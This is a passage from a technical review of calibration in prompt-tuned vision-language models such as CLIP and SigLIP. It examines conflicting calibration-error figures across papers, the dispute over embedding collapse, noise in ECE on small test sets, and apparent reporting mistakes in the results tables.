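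For ProDA, the whole gap comes from four datasets (EuroSAT, SUN397, FGVCAircraft and DTD). On SUN397, the ECE is 1.49% in one paper and 14.08% in the other. ProDA's accuracy there is 65.0% in the 2026 runs, 10 points below zero-shot CLIP's. When Ahamed and colleagues added their own loss to ProDA, accuracy on SUN397 was 78.9%, a jump too large to attribute confidently to a calibration loss. The ProDA runs without that loss may have been poor. Both groups say they used the official code, and neither gives enough detail to settle the matter.

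The newer methods' apparent gains depend on the baseline used for ProDA's novel-class calibration error. TCPT reduces the error by 5.6 points and M-PFT reduces it by 5.0 from a baseline of 9.03%, but the reductions would be 1.1 and 0.6 points from a baseline of 4.54%.

The studies also conflict under covariate shift. Wang, Li and Wei report an accuracy of 47.7% and an ECE of 12.42% for MaPLe on ImageNet-A, while Sharifdeen and colleagues report 68.3% and 2.52%. A shorter list of candidate classes might explain the difference. The 2026 paper gives separate results for base and novel classes on the shifted datasets, but the two sets of numbers are almost identical, which would not happen if they came from separate halves of the classes.

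### Do the text embeddings spread or collapse?

The studies' explanations conflict more directly than their numbers. Wang, Li and Wei argue that cross-entropy pushes all class names apart and so raises confidence. Ahamed and colleagues argue that it draws the base classes together, an effect they call embedding collapse, and so makes the model underconfident on them.

Both claims are about how close each class lies to its nearest neighbours. One group describes this closeness using distances and the other using angles, but the two increase together for embeddings of length one, so the accounts contradict each other on base classes. They don't necessarily conflict on novel classes, because Ahamed and colleagues attribute overconfidence there to drift away from the zero-shot embeddings.

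Of the two groups, only Wang, Li and Wei compared the spacing of text features before and after training. They found more text divergence after CoOp on UCF101, for both base and novel classes. Ahamed and colleagues relate angles to ECE across datasets and compare two versions of their own method, but neither comparison establishes whether ordinary prompt learning had narrowed the angles.

Wang, Li and Wei define text divergence with "a distance metric like cosine similarity", but cosine similarity is high when embeddings are close. If they had averaged similarities, a higher divergence score would mean that the text embeddings had collapsed together. They very likely used a distance, since the gap between the top logit and the others also widened in their tests, but they should have made this clear in the definition.

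MaPLe's mean confidence rose with training, which is evidence against collapse as the main cause of underconfidence. Over ten datasets, zero-shot CLIP has a base-class accuracy of 69.2% and an ECE of 3.79%, so its mean confidence is at most 73.0%. MaPLe has an accuracy of 82.4% and an ECE of 3.29%, so its mean confidence is at least 79.1%, which is at least 6 points higher. Where MaPLe is underconfident, the simpler explanation is that its accuracy rose even more than its confidence.

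Work on test-time tuning seems to contradict both accounts, because there more spread goes with less overconfidence. A small calculation helps here. Let $\bar w$ be the mean of the class embeddings, and move every class away from it by the same factor $a$:

$$w'_c=\bar w+a\,(w_c-\bar w).$$

If we ignore the rescaling to length one, spreading the classes evenly by a factor $a$ multiplies each logit by $a$ and adds a constant that is the same for every class. The constant cancels in the softmax, so even spreading is the same as temperature scaling with $T=1/a$, which always raises confidence when $a>1$. C-TPT and its successors therefore can't be reducing overconfidence by spreading the classes evenly.

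What matters for confidence is the spread in the direction of the image. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the text embeddings, the variance of the logits for an image $v$ is

$$\text{Var}_c(\tau\,v\cdot w_c)=\tau^2\,v^\top\Sigma\,v.$$

The total spread is the sum of the diagonal of $\Sigma$, and it can rise while the spread along the image, $v^\top\Sigma v$, falls. For example, if the total rises from 0.30 to 0.36 but the spread along the image falls from 0.0004 to 0.0002, the class names are farther apart, yet the standard deviation of the logits drops from 2 to 1.4. Minimizing cross-entropy on labelled images favours a larger spread along the images, but minimizing a penalty computed only from text does not.

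Text divergence, dispersion and nearest-neighbour angles all leave out the images, so none of them can settle the dispute alone. A decisive study would compare the same prompts before and after training, reporting the nearest-neighbour angle, $v^\top\Sigma v$, accuracy and mean confidence separately for base and novel classes. If the base-class angles shrink in the underconfident methods, collapse does occur. One could then, without retraining, use the formula for even spreading to shrink the classes back to their zero-shot spacing, which leaves every prediction unchanged, and see how much overconfidence remains.

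### Small test sets and few runs

ECE is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because accuracy in a finite bin differs from confidence by chance. For a bin with $n_m$ images and a true accuracy of $p$, the expected gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi\,n_m}}.$$

The novel-class test sets range from 828 images for DTD to 25,000 for ImageNet. A perfectly calibrated model whose predictions filled 15 bins evenly from 0 to 100% confidence would, by chance alone, have an expected ECE of 4.2% on DTD and 0.8% on ImageNet. With 30 bins, the DTD figure would be 6.0%. Real models make more of their predictions at high confidence, where chance gaps between confidence and accuracy are smaller, so these figures are somewhat high for them. Still, some of zero-shot CLIP's 6.86% ECE on DTD must be noise. Noise can't explain a 10-point difference between methods, but it could explain a half-point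 difference on a small dataset.

Fewer bins reduce the noise but let more overconfidence and underconfidence cancel.

Most of these papers average three runs, so their results on single datasets are still noisy. For CoCoOp on the novel classes of Flowers102, the variance across runs that Sharifdeen and colleagues report corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.0 points of ECE, so the average of three runs has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Averaging over nine datasets reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points. TCPT's 1.7-point improvement for CoCoOp is therefore probably real, but the 0.05-point difference between TCPT and M-PFT is too small to be meaningful. Repeated runs with the same code also don't measure differences between laboratories, which reached 4.5 points for ProDA.

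### What averages and signs conceal

An average over datasets gives the 828 images from DTD as much weight as the 25,000 from ImageNet, and it can hide large differences on individual datasets. KgCoOp's average novel-class ECE differs by 0.7 points between the 2024 and 2026 papers, but its ECE on FGVCAircraft is 12.53% in one and 6.06% in the other. Averages over methods can also hide differences. With SigLIP, TCPT left the mean novel-class ECE of nine methods at 4.3%, but it lowered MaPLe's ECE by 1.3 points and raised KgCoOp's by 1.0.

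Wang, Li and Wei combine the calibration errors for base and novel classes in a column labelled as harmonic means, but the numbers are ordinary averages. Ordinary averages are the better choice for errors. A harmonic mean is pulled towards the smaller value, so it suits accuracy, where one poor result should count heavily, but it understates a large error when the other is small. The harmonic mean would be 5.1% for both CoOp and KgCoOp, even though CoOp's novel-class error is more than three times KgCoOp's. The ordinary averages are 8.8% for CoOp and 5.2% for KgCoOp.

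ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which matters most for claims about underconfidence. Both 2026 papers describe lower base-class ECE as correcting underconfidence, though CoOp's largest base-class calibration error, on aircraft, almost certainly came from overconfidence. Reporting mean confidence beside accuracy, as the 2024 study does in its appendix, would show the direction of the error without extra work.

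### What the other metrics add

Adaptive calibration error, which puts equal numbers of samples in each bin, rarely changes the result. On novel classes, it differs from ECE by at most 0.1 points for all seven methods in the 2024 study. In the TCPT paper, however, the two metrics disagree for CoOp. Its adaptive errors on novel classes are 18.33% on Flowers102 and 26.88% on DTD, while its ECEs are 12.13% and 20.82%. These adaptive errors almost equal the 2024 study's ECEs. The two metrics were evidently computed on different models, so the reported fall in adaptive error, from 14.09% to 4.83%, starts from the wrong baseline.

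Maximum calibration error should be the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, so it can't be smaller than ECE, which is a weighted average of those gaps. Yet Wang and colleagues report a maximum error of 3.80% and an ECE of 13.84% for CoOp, and the other three papers also report maximum errors below ECE. The code probably multiplies each gap by the bin's share of the images before taking the maximum. If so, the result is the largest contribution to ECE from any bin, and it doesn't support the claim in both 2026 papers that their methods reduce the worst-case error. Even the correct calculation can be misleading, because a bin with only two images can easily have a very large gap.

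The proximity-informed error, which also groups images by how isolated they are, adds the most information. On novel classes it is 14.71% for CoOp, barely above the ECE, but 6.67% for KgCoOp, compared with an ECE of 4.36%. KgCoOp is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, so its errors partly cancel out within ECE's bins, whereas CoOp is overconfident almost everywhere and few of its errors cancel. CoOp's error is 2.2 times KgCoOp's by the proximity-informed metric, compared with 3.2 times by ECE. Some of the increase over ECE may be noise, because finer groups contain fewer images.

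### A repeated row

In the TCPT paper's base-class results for KgCoOp with ZS-Norm, every accuracy and ECE except ImageNet's repeats the value for novel classes. This error could mislead anyone choosing a method, because the row's average ECE of 4.24% would make ZS-Norm the best correction for KgCoOp on base classes, ahead of TCPT at 5.47%. The supplement gives a more plausible adaptive error of 8.91% for the same combination, but most of the values in that average match the ECEs printed for Penalty, so the two methods' labels may have been switched. The base-class figures for both methods are best left out of any comparison.

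The paper's medical results contain a smaller repetition, where margin-based label smoothing has exactly the same accuracy and ECE as plain cross-entropy for one model and dataset.

### Beyond CLIP and the usual datasets

SigLIP follows the CLIP pattern on novel classes but not on base classes. Averaged over nine methods and ten datasets, prompt learning raised CLIP's base-class ECE from 3.79% to 4.54% but lowered SigLIP's from 4.64% to 2.75%. On novel classes, it raised ECE for both models, from 4.65% to 5.98% for CLIP and from 3.22% to 4.31% for SigLIP.

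EuroSAT accounts for nearly 80% of SigLIP's increase in calibration error on new classes. Without that dataset, SigLIP's average error rises only from 3.12% to 3.37%, while CLIP's still rises from 4.16% to 5.44%. CoOp remains poorly calibrated with SigLIP even when EuroSAT is excluded, with an error of 5.83%. CoOp therefore seems to harm calibration on new classes with both models, while the harm from more restrained methods appears mostly with CLIP.

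CoOp is usually well calibrated on familiar classes in the standard datasets, but this can't be taken for granted on medical images. Ordinary prompt learning was poorly calibrated in the tissue-image tests by Sharifdeen and colleagues, though the paper doesn't separate base from novel classes. The colon-tissue test by Wang, Li and Wei showed that zero-shot CLIP can also be a poor reference on such images.

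The ranking of corrections also changes from one medical model to another. Penalty and TCPT nearly tie on average, but which one is better calibrated depends on the model and the dataset. On DigestPath, a set of digestive-tissue images, Penalty has a lower ECE than TCPT with PLIP (2.40% versus 4.71%) but a higher one with QuiltNet (17.53% versus 6.49%). On PanNuke, which covers tissue from many organs, Penalty stays below 3.5% with both models, while TCPT is above 12%.

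MVC-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for the calibration of medical image-text models, is meant to fill this gap. Ahamed and colleagues say it also stabilises decision boundaries with a mean-variance margin, the idea behind TCPT's first loss. It shares authors with both TCPT and M-PFT, so tests by a separate group would still be valuable, preferably with some diagnoses held out of training.
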